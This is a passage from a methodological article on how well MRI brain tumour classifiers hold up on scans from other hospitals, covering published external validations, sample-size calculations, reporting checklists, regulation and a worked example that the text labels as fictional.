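The external scans may not have been fully independent either. According to RSNA, the study's data included BraTS and the TCGA collections. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that the external set came from BraTS 2018, BraTS 2019 and a collection of low-grade gliomas. BraTS contains many TCGA patients, so the researchers would have had to remove any shared patients from the training set or the external set to keep the two independent. RSNA's press release doesn't mention this step, although a press release might well leave it out.

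Van der Voort, Incekara and colleagues (2023) had the most varied training data of the glioma studies. In *Combined molecular subtyping, grading, and segmentation of glioma using multi-task deep learning*, they trained one CNN on 1,508 patients from 16 institutes. The network takes whole volumes from all four standard MRI sequences, outlines the tumour and predicts its grade, IDH mutation status and 1p/19q co-deletion status. The co-deletion is a loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 that marks a type of glioma called oligodendroglioma. The study included every patient who had all four sequences, regardless of scan quality.

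The test set was 240 TCGA patients from 13 institutes. The researchers removed TCGA patients from the BraTS part of their training data, chose all settings using other patients' data and ran the test once. The paper calls the 13 institutes "different", which could mean different from each other or from the 16 in the training data, so the same hospital may have contributed patients to both the training and test data. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, calculated from the patients whose status is known.

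| Task | AUC | Accuracy | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.90 | 84% | 59% |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.85 | 89% | 89% |
| Grade 2, 3 or 4 | 0.81 | 71% | 55% |
| Grade 2 or 3 against grade 4 | 0.91 | 84% | 55% |

The last row uses the same division as studies on BraTS 2020, where several papers report accuracies of 96 to 97 percent. On patients from another collection, accuracy was 84 percent and balanced accuracy about 83 percent. The two sets of results come from different networks and patients, so the gap of 12 to 13 points does not measure the effect of changing hospitals alone. Still, training on a much larger and more varied set than BraTS was not enough to reach 96 percent on other patients.

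The network found 95 percent of grade 4 tumours and 75 percent of grade 2 tumours but, as Pitarch and colleagues noted, few of grade 3. Van der Voort and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels may partly explain this, since pathologists often disagree about grades 2 and 3 and nobody reviewed the tissue centrally. The network's 89 percent accuracy for 1p/19q status is no better than always answering "intact", and it recognised 39 percent of the co-deleted tumours.

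The AUC of 0.90 for IDH mutation depends heavily on tumour grade. Of the 88 mutated tumours in the test set, 83 were grade 2 or 3, and most tumours without the mutation were grade 4. Classifying tumours only by whether they were grade 4 would give an AUC of about 0.89. Among the grade 2 and 3 tumours, the network's AUC was 0.81 (95 percent interval 0.72 to 0.89), which is a better estimate of how well it recognises the mutation itself. Van der Voort and colleagues tried to predict MGMT methylation early in the study but stopped because the results were poor.

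In one of its confident errors, the network classified a grade 2 oligodendroglioma as grade 4, probably because it treated bright spots on the contrast-enhanced scan as leaking contrast agent. The same spots were bright on the scan before the injection, so they were most likely calcium. A radiologist comparing the two scans would usually notice this.

### The 63.10 percent on clinical scans

The lowest accuracy in this literature is 63.10 percent, which Asare contrasts with results on curated collections. It comes from a 2025 conference paper by Raviprakash and colleagues, which Asare cites as *Brain Tumour Detection and Segmentation using Swin Transformer V2 and Swin U-Net*. The paper also reports a Dice score of 0.76 for outlining tumours, well below the scores of leading programs on BraTS.

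Asare attributes part of the difficulty to unequal class sizes. The 18-type study is a better guide to the effect of changing hospitals because it tested the same network at the training hospital, where accuracy was about 73 percent, and elsewhere, where it was about the same. Most of that study's shortfall from 96 percent comes from the number of tumour types and the use of ordinary hospital patients, and little from the change of hospital.

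### What the scores that held up have in common

The table compares the larger tests. The last row is the IDH result of Christodoulou and colleagues, whose external patients had already received treatment.

| Study | Training data | External test | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Brain Tumor Diagnosis* | 37,871 patients, one hospital | 1,039 patients, three hospitals | 73.0% accuracy | 73.6–81.2% |
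| Seven-class CNN reported by RSNA | 1,396 scans, several sources | 348 scans, gliomas only | 93.4% accuracy | 92.0% |
| Van der Voort and colleagues, IDH | 1,508 patients, 16 institutes | 240 patients, 13 institutes | not in the results table | AUC 0.90 |
| Christodoulou and colleagues, IDH | Two American centres | 558 treated patients | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.77 |

The first three studies used whole scans, not single slices, and had at least a thousand training cases. Their labels came largely from tissue samples. Two of the studies drew their training data from several sources. The third, the Tiantan study, shows that a single hospital can supply enough variety if it contributes two decades of scans from tens of thousands of patients.

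Varied training data and whole-volume input may make a network robust, and there is some direct evidence for the effect of varied data. Van der Voort and colleagues retrained their network on subsets of the data and got the best results from the full set in almost all cases, though the full set has more patients as well as more varied ones. Suleman and colleagues found that performance dropped less on external data in studies that trained on scans from several centres. One of these studies classified bone metastases on CT with 92.3 percent accuracy internally and 91.1 percent externally. But the studies addressed different diseases, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the task.

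The evidence for whole-volume input is weaker. None of the three brain tumour studies tested the same network on whole scans and on single slices at a new hospital. Even if whole scans don't make a classifier more robust, a hospital can use them as they are, without anyone having to choose the slice that shows the tumour.

All three studies date from 2021 to 2023, and newer networks may do better. The more recent external results, from Christodoulou and colleagues and from Asare, both published in 2026, do not show this yet. In Asare's tests, networks that scored equally on the Kaggle composite differed widely on the *BDNeuro-MRI* images, which are not part of it.

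*Automated detection of critical findings in multi-parametric brain MRI* describes a network trained to recognise abnormal scans, fresh strokes, bleeding and mass effect (pressure on the brain from something that takes up space). The study used 13,215 clinical brain MRI examinations and set aside about 8 percent of them for external testing. The network does not identify the type of tumour, but the study includes the normal scans and other diseases that tumour-type studies leave out.

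### Foundation models for brain MRI

A foundation model is a large network that first learns from a huge collection of images without diagnostic labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a scan. Researchers then adjust it to a task with relatively few labelled examples. The first stage can include scans from hundreds of sources, which might make the model less dependent on any one scanner. This can't be assumed, however, since MedSigLIP-448, a foundation model, lost the most on outside images in Asare's results.

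A competition called FOMO26 set out to test pretrained models on hospital data. *FOMO26*, by Cerri, Munk and colleagues, describes a pretraining collection of more than 300,000 brain MRI scans from about 60,000 people and 920 public sources. The organisers measure performance on hidden clinical scans from several institutions, with hundreds to thousands of cases per task. Hidden data are especially important here because a model pretrained on most public brain scans may already have been trained on scans from patients in any public test set, though without their diagnoses.

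FOMO26's *The Foundation Model Challenge for Brain MRI at MICCAI 2026* lists seven tasks, with results scheduled for October 2026. They include outlining meningiomas and recognising fresh strokes on scans from Denmark and India. Another task checks whether a model's features reveal a patient's demographic group or how the scan was made, which resembles Asare's test for traces of the source. None of the tasks is to classify tumours by type, so even a clear win for foundation models would be only indirect evidence about tumour classifiers.

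### Regulatory clearance

None of the 117 studies that Almudaimeegh and colleagues reviewed reports that a regulator has cleared its network, so the published accuracies of 96 percent and above belong to research software. Cleared products for brain tumours may still exist, because companies can get clearance without publishing the kind of paper that such a review includes. The reviewers rated 71 of the studies as having a high risk of bias on readiness for clinical use, a category that covers tests with radiologists, prospective trials and estimates of uncertainty.

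By late 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 devices using AI or machine learning, most of them for radiology, according to a count cited by Suleman and colleagues. One of the six systems in their review, a program for detecting prostate cancer on MRI, carries the European CE mark. Its AUC was 0.95 internally and 0.91 externally, and its sensitivity and specificity changed by only one point each. A hospital would want this kind of evidence for a brain tumour classifier, and the evidence would have to concern classification, because a good record in outlining tumours or measuring their volume does not show that a program can tell a glioblastoma from a metastasis.

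## Designing an external validation across scanners and hospitals

The quality of an external validation depends mostly on decisions researchers make before they see any results. They have to decide what the tool is for, which patients to include, how many they need and what score would count as failure. If they decide afterwards, they can usually find a group of patients or a threshold that gives a high score, such as 96 percent.

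### The clinical use and the acceptable error

The same network needs a different test for each job it might do.

| Use | Most harmful error | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: moving suspicious scans up the reading queue | A tumour stays in the ordinary queue | Minimum sensitivity, and the largest share of scans that may move up |
| Second reader: checking scans that a radiologist has read | Radiologist and network miss the same tumour | Share of the radiologist's misses that the network finds, and re-reads per tumour found |
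| Typing before surgery | A wrong type changes the treatment | Minimum positive predictive value for each type |

When a network is used for triage, a missed tumour means a delay, because a radiologist still reads every scan. A network used as a second reader helps only by finding tumours the radiologist missed. If radiologists miss 10 of 100 tumours and the network misses the same ten faint ones, it finds no additional tumours, despite its 90 percent sensitivity. Testing a network as a second reader therefore requires the radiologists' original reports to identify the tumours they missed.

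When a network identifies a tumour's type before surgery, the surgeon wants to know how often such an answer is right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers predictive values, which measure this, more relevant to clinicians than sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often the network is right given the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet. A mistake can lead to the wrong treatment, because surgeons usually remove as much of a glioblastoma as they safely can, whereas doctors mostly treat a lymphoma of the brain with drugs after a biopsy.

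For each quantity, the researchers then write down the lowest value at which the clinic would still use the tool. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard rule for diagnostic tests, under which sensitivity and specificity must each meet their own minimum. High specificity then cannot make up for low sensitivity, whereas it can in an accuracy figure.

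### Freezing the model

Freezing has to cover every step from the scan to the classifier's output. That includes the network's weights, the software that identifies, aligns and resamples the sequences, the brightness normalisation, the rule that combines slices into one answer per patient, and the threshold. Researchers can publish a hash of the whole package so that others can later check that nobody altered it. They also have to decide in advance what the program does when a scan lacks a sequence or a processing step fails.

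Researchers may be most tempted to adjust the threshold. If they pick the value that works best on the new hospital's patients, the test is no longer external. If a hospital has good reason to want its own threshold, researchers can choose it on patients from January to March, for example, and test it on patients from April onwards. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models in medicine, recommends describing any such updating and reporting the updated model's performance.

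*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models, also includes the question of whether a model's inputs are available when the model is used. A triage network that needs a contrast-enhanced T1 scan cannot help patients scanned without contrast agent.

### Choosing hospitals and patients

The hospitals should differ in scanner maker, field strength, and whether they provide general or specialist care, as future users will. In prostate MRI, networks trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost 0.05 in AUC on average when tested on another, according to a study of 5,478 examinations from 13 European centres described by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. If only one hospital in a test uses a certain scanner, the scanner's effect cannot be separated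 from that of the hospital's patients, so each type of scanner should appear at two hospitals or more.

The hospitals used for external validation must not have supplied any training data. The BraTS organisers do not reveal which institution a scan came from, so the developers of a network trained on BraTS have to ask each hospital whether it ever contributed. General hospitals also refer tumour patients to specialist centres, so the same person may have scans at both. Researchers should compare patient lists where privacy rules allow it, and run the duplicate search on the images.

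The patients should be consecutive, meaning everyone who had a brain MRI for the relevant reason between two dates, because hand-picked cases tend to be clear ones. Suleman and colleagues rated the neck-fracture study in their review as having a high risk of selection bias because it used 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. Its external specificity of 70 percent is also uncertain, since with only 50 fracture-free patients the Wilson interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent.

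Consecutive recruitment finds few patients with tumours, but researchers can include more without hand-picking them. They list every patient from a longer period, keep all those with a tumour and sample, for example, every thirteenth patient without one. Because they know the sampling fraction, they can estimate the results for the full list.

The test should include the cases that public collections leave out:

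- **Normal scans and harmless findings.** These measure false alarms.
- **Tumour types absent from the training data.** A network trained on glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour will meet metastases and lymphomas.
- **Conditions that mimic tumours.** An abscess can form a bright ring like a glioblastoma's. A recent stroke causes swelling, and demyelination, the loss of the insulation around nerve fibres, can produce a large patch that takes up contrast agent.
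- **Scans after surgery.** Cavities and scars can look like tumours or hide them.
- **Incomplete or blurred scans.** Patients move, and hospitals often skip a sequence.

Researchers have to define the right answer for cases such as abscesses before the test. In triage, moving an abscess up the queue is useful because it is an emergency. If the classifier is used to identify the tumour type before surgery, the only acceptable response to an abscess is to decline to name a tumour.

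The results should include scans that the program cannot process. If it fails on 20 of 160 tumour scans and finds the tumour in 126 of the other 140, its sensitivity is 90 percent on the scans it processed but 79 percent on all 160. A hospital would get the lower sensitivity unless its staff caught every failure.

### The reference standard

The reference standard is the diagnosis against which researchers score the network. For tumours that surgeons remove or biopsy, it should be the pathologist's result under the current WHO classification, including the genetic tests. Restricting the study to those patients would bias it by leaving out the tumours that doctors only monitor. For example, if 60 of 100 tumours have a tissue diagnosis and the network detects 57 of them, but only 30 of the 40 monitored ones, its sensitivity is 95 percent on the tissue cases and 87 percent overall.

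When no tissue is available, the reference diagnosis usually comes from follow-up. A patient might count as tumour-free if no tumour appears on scans or in the medical record over the following year. The follow-up period should be long enough to reveal a missed tumour, but not so long that a tumour that grew after the original scan counts as missed. For monitored tumours, two neuroradiologists can agree on the type from the whole series of scans.

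The people who set the reference diagnosis must not see the network's answer. Moons and colleagues also ask whether the assessors set it without using the model's input data. A neuroradiologist who reads the same MRI scan as the network cannot meet that condition. If a tumour is invisible on the scan, both will miss it and the network's "no tumour" will be counted as correct. Reference diagnoses based on tissue or follow-up avoid this error.

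### How many patients

A common formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* attributes to Buderer, gives the number of tumour patients needed to estimate a sensitivity *Se* to within a margin *L* either way:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *L*².

For a sensitivity near 90 percent and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients with a tumour. A margin of 3 points requires 385. Replacing *Se* with the specificity gives the number of patients without a tumour, which is 369 for a specificity of 96 percent and a margin of 2 points.

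Dividing the number of tumour patients by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive patients to recruit.

| Patients | Share with a tumour | Scans for a 5-point margin | Scans for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese hospitals | 21% | about 660 | about 1,830 |
| British referrals for suspected cancer | 3% | about 4,600 | about 12,800 |
| Headache patients in Spain | 1.2% | about 11,500 | about 32,000 |

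To report a separate figure for each kind of scanner, researchers need the full number of tumour patients in each group. Four manufacturers at two field strengths make eight groups, so researchers need 8 × 139, or about 1,100, tumour patients for the wider margin and about 3,100 for the narrower one. A study with 139 tumour patients spread over the eight groups has about 17 in each. If a network finds 15 of 17, its true sensitivity on that scanner could be anywhere from about 66 to 97 percent.

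The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed. For the same sensitivity and margins, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating a blood test, lists 158 and 417 cases. These numbers fit the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is wider than the simple interval. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses the exact interval for its tables.

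A more important limitation is that the formula ensures a certain precision but not a good chance of showing that sensitivity is above the minimum acceptable level. If the true sensitivity is 90 percent and the minimum is 85 percent, the lower limit of the Wilson interval from 139 tumour patients will be above the minimum only about one time in three. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 360 patients. If the minimum is 80 percent, 139 patients give a chance of about 90 percent.

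Requiring every hospital to pass further lowers the chance of success. With four hospitals and a 90 percent chance at each, all four will pass only about 66 percent of the time, even if the network is good enough everywhere. Enrolling about 160 tumour patients per hospital raises that to about 80 percent. With eight scanner groups of 139 tumour patients each, the chance that all pass is 43 percent. Researchers who ignore this may reject a sound network or be tempted to drop the rule once one hospital narrowly fails.

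Checking a classifier's predicted probabilities takes more patients than checking its yes-or-no answers. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent, the share who deteriorated ranged from about 60 to 100 percent across the studies, so a study of this size could make a good model look badly calibrated.

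For that model, Riley and colleagues calculated that 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide, but 949 would be needed to estimate the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if its probabilities are too extreme. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and make the calibration curve only slightly more precise, which they consider hard to justify. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) repeats the calculation for the same model, allowing for uncertainty about its true performance, and gets 1,064 patients for the slope.

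These numbers do not apply to tumour classifiers, because they depend on prevalence and on the spread of the predicted probabilities. Riley and colleagues provide a free program, *pmvalsampsize*, that does the calculation for other models. For models with several classes, *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) found no established method. Its workaround was to do the calculation for each pair of classes and take the largest result. Researchers should also allow for missing data. If they expect 5 percent of patients to lack a result, they need 949 / 0.95, or 999 patients.

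### Rare tumours

If a type makes up 2 percent of all tumours, a study needs about 7,000 tumour patients to include 139 with that type. No single hospital is likely to have that many, so researchers have to accept a smaller sample.

Investigators who expect too few cases of a rare tumour type can add archived ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a similar approach in a 2026 study of a test for respiratory viruses. The sample size was based on an average prevalence of 10 percent, which did not guarantee enough positive samples for each virus, so the plan from the start was to add archived and artificially prepared samples of the rare ones. Archived tumour cases also need a selection rule set in advance, such as every patient with the diagnosis since 2015, and a separate line in the results. Artificial images are much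 weaker evidence, because they contain only the features that their makers knew to include.

Another option is to merge rare types that lead to the same treatment decision. If neither is possible, the paper should give the raw count and make no claim. Even if a network identifies 20 of 20 cases correctly, the Wilson interval has a lower bound of 84 percent. The tool can also be designed not to name types with so few test cases.

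### What the results have to show

The main result is a table with one row per hospital, showing sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. The lower limit of each interval should be above the floor in every row. An average is not enough, because good results at a large hospital can hide bad results at a small one. Claiming success only at the hospitals that passed is also misleading. If a network's true sensitivity were exactly at the floor at eight hospitals, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 18 percent.

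Beyond this table, a hospital needs four more kinds of result.

**Errors by class.** The paper should give the full confusion matrix for each hospital.

**Calibration.** The paper should compare predicted and observed probabilities at each hospital, particularly around the threshold.

For unfamiliar input such as abscesses, strokes and unknown tumour types, the paper should list the network's classification and confidence. If the tool can leave a scan unclassified, the paper should also report how often this happens on ordinary cases, since a tool that rejects a third of all scans saves little work.

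To test how the network affects radiologists' diagnoses, each radiologist reads the same scans twice, once with the network's answer and once without, several weeks apart and in random order. The analysis should treat both the patients and the radiologists as samples, because a result from three radiologists may not hold for a fourth. It should also count the correct diagnoses that radiologists changed to wrong ones after seeing the network's answer, because an average improvement can hide this harm.

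### Leave-one-hospital-out testing

A group with training data from several hospitals can estimate how much results will vary between hospitals before recruiting anyone new. It trains the network on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been left out once. The *Comment on Rastogi et al* recommends this kind of test for brain tumour classifiers to measure how much a random split inflates accuracy.

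Suppose six hospitals give sensitivities of 96, 94, 93, 91, 88 and 84 percent. The average is 91 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 86 to 96. The interval for a seventh hospital's sensitivity is much wider, starting at about 79 percent. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* recommends reporting how performance varies between hospitals, but a prediction for the next hospital is even more useful.

Leave-one-hospital-out testing is a good way to decide whether a full external validation is worth doing, but it cannot replace one. With six hospitals, it tests six slightly different networks rather than the final one, and the researchers have usually seen all the data while designing the method.

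### Silent prospective trials

In a silent trial, the frozen program runs on every new scan at a hospital, but the staff treating the patients cannot see its answers. Researchers compare these answers with the final diagnoses months later. Wrong answers pose no risk to patients, and the hospital discovers practical problems that don't show up in archived data, such as mislabelled sequences, scans that arrive in pieces and results that come too late to be useful.

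A silent trial can take about a year. A hospital that performs 4,800 brain MRI scans a year, 3 percent of them on patients with a tumour, will see 144 tumours, about the number needed for a 5-point margin of error. None of the six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed reported prospective use in a clinic. Measuring whether the tool changes decisions requires a different trial, in which doctors see its answers.

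### Monitoring after scanner or software changes

A new scanner, a new contrast agent or an update to the scanner's reconstruction software can alter the images. The hospital should keep a log of such changes and check the tool after each one. An update to the tool itself is easier to check because staff can rerun a fixed set of old scans and compare the answers, but this doesn't test how the tool performs on images from a new scanner.

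A simple way to detect problems is to track the share of scans that the tool flags. With a prevalence of 3 percent, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 96 percent, it should flag about 6.6 percent of scans. In a month with 400 scans, random variation alone will almost always leave that share between about 3 and 10 percent. If it jumps to 14 percent after a software update, something is wrong.

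This signal detects extra false alarms but not missed tumours. If sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, the share of flagged scans drops by only 0.3 points, too little to notice. Detecting such a loss requires comparing the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses. At 12 tumours a month, collecting another 139 cases takes almost a year. After a major change, a hospital may therefore want to return to silent running, or collect recent tumour cases from other sites with the same scanner and software.

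### What the checklists ask for

Four guidelines cover this kind of study. Three of them are for writing it up, and PROBAST+AI is for judging it.

Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti's *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024) lists 44 items, including whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, how the researchers handled missing data, the scanner manufacturer and slice thickness, the source of the reference standard, and the intended sample size. Under CLAIM, training and test data should generally share no patients, and researchers should include a confusion matrix. The checklist discourages the word "validation", because engineers use it for tuning, and recommends "external testing" for what this section describes.

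The *TRIPOD+AI statement* lists 27 main items for authors to report, including the justification for the number of patients, differences between the training and test settings, whether those who assessed the outcome were blinded, and results with confidence intervals for important subgroups.

STARD-AI covers studies of AI diagnostic accuracy. It extends STARD, an older guideline that asks for a diagram of how patients moved through the study and a table of test results against the reference standard. The 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific guidance. Some references to STARD-AI predate the finished guideline, which came out in 2025. For example, *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation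 of Glioblastoma*, an external validation from 2022, reports following STARD-AI, although the *TRIPOD+AI statement* still listed it as in preparation in 2024.

PROBAST+AI has 18 questions on model evaluation, grouped under participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. They cover, for example, whether the patients were representative, whether the sample was large enough, whether the researchers avoided data leakage, and whether they assessed calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination. Users rate separately whether the study matches their intended use. A study of surgical patients can therefore have a low risk of bias but little relevance to a headache clinic.

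A study can follow a checklist and still have a weak test. Under CLAIM, a study can omit external data if the authors note and justify the omission. Moons and colleagues allow a rating of low overall risk of bias for a model tested only internally, if the dataset was large and the answers to the other questions are good. Compliance with CLAIM has also been poor. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers from 2018 to 2021 against the original 42 items, and the average paper met 20. Tejani and colleagues point out that they did not design CLAIM as a scoring system, so this average is only a rough measure.

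### What regulators expect

In the United States, software that interprets scans for diagnosis is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it before sale. Most radiology software takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a triage tool mainly has to show that the tool performs well enough on its own, while the maker of software that characterises a lesion also has to show that it improves radiologists' performance. In its guidance, the FDA calls for test data independent of the training data and for results broken down by factors such as scanner type.

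A maker that expects to update its network can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The class rises with the harm a wrong answer could cause. The maker also needs a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The AI Act of 2024 classes such devices as high-risk and adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, so makers have to check which ones apply when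 they bring a product to market.

Neither system requires testing at every hospital that buys the product. Clearance is evidence that the tool worked on the maker's test patients, and the hospital still has to find out how similar those patients are to its own.

### Whether one external test is enough

A sceptic could object that none of this establishes general validity, because four hospitals are a tiny sample of the world's hospitals, and the scanners and patients at those four will change. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* says, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model."

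The objection is correct, but it is a reason to test more often. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug or device that a company develops once and others evaluate many times. On this view, each hospital should run its own check before using the model and repeat it after major changes.

Most hospitals have too few tumour patients for a full study, but they can run a small test that detects gross failure. Suppose a large external validation has found a sensitivity of 90 percent, and a hospital runs the tool on its last 30 tumour patients, having decided beforehand to stop if the tool misses seven or more. If sensitivity at the hospital is also 90 percent, the tool will miss that many less than 3 percent of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 70 percent, the test will detect the fall about 84 percent of the time. The test will miss a fall to 80 percent more often than not, so it depends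 on the large validation having shown that results vary little between hospitals.

### A fictional example

Suppose a group has trained a CNN on the four-class Kaggle composite and reports 96 percent accuracy on the dataset's test folder. A network of four hospitals wants to use the CNN to triage patients referred with a suspected tumour, about 3 percent of whom have one.

The hospitals require at least 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity at each site. The developers freeze the network and use their own validation patients to choose a rule for combining its slice predictions into one prediction per scan. Nanfang Hospital and Tianjin Medical University's General Hospital cannot take part because the composite includes Figshare slices from their patients.

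Each of the four hospitals lists about 5,300 consecutive patients, then includes all 160 with a tumour and every thirteenth patient among the rest, about 400. Diagnoses come from pathologists' reports and a year of follow-up. If the true sensitivity is 90 percent and the true specificity 95 percent at every hospital, the classifier has about a 70 percent chance of meeting the minimums for both at all four. The results follow, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

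| Hospital | Tumours found | Sensitivity | Tumour-free patients cleared | Specificity | Accuracy at 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 of 160 | 94% (89–97) | 384 of 400 | 96% (94–98) | 96% |
| B | 147 of 160 | 92% (87–95) | 380 of 400 | 95% (92–97) | 95% |
| C | 144 of 160 | 90% (84–94) | 352 of 400 | 88% (84–91) | 88% |
| D | 128 of 160 | 80% (73–85) | 378 of 400 | 94.5% (92–96) | 94% |
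| All | 569 of 640 | 89% (86–91) | 1,494 of 1,600 | 93% (92–94) | 93% |

The combined results meet both floors, but hospitals C and D each fail one. Hospital C is a stroke centre, and 31 of its 48 false alarms are strokes. Only about 19 percent of its positive results would be right, compared with 42 percent at hospital A. Hospital D often scans new patients without contrast agent, and 24 of its 32 missed tumours are on such scans. Its accuracy of 94 percent does not reveal this problem, because missing one tumour in five lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points when 3 percent of patients have a tumour.

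Hospitals A and B go on to a silent trial. The developers add strokes and scans without contrast agent to the training data and train a new network. The patients whose scans revealed the faults can no longer be used to test it externally, so hospitals C and D begin a new list of consecutive patients.
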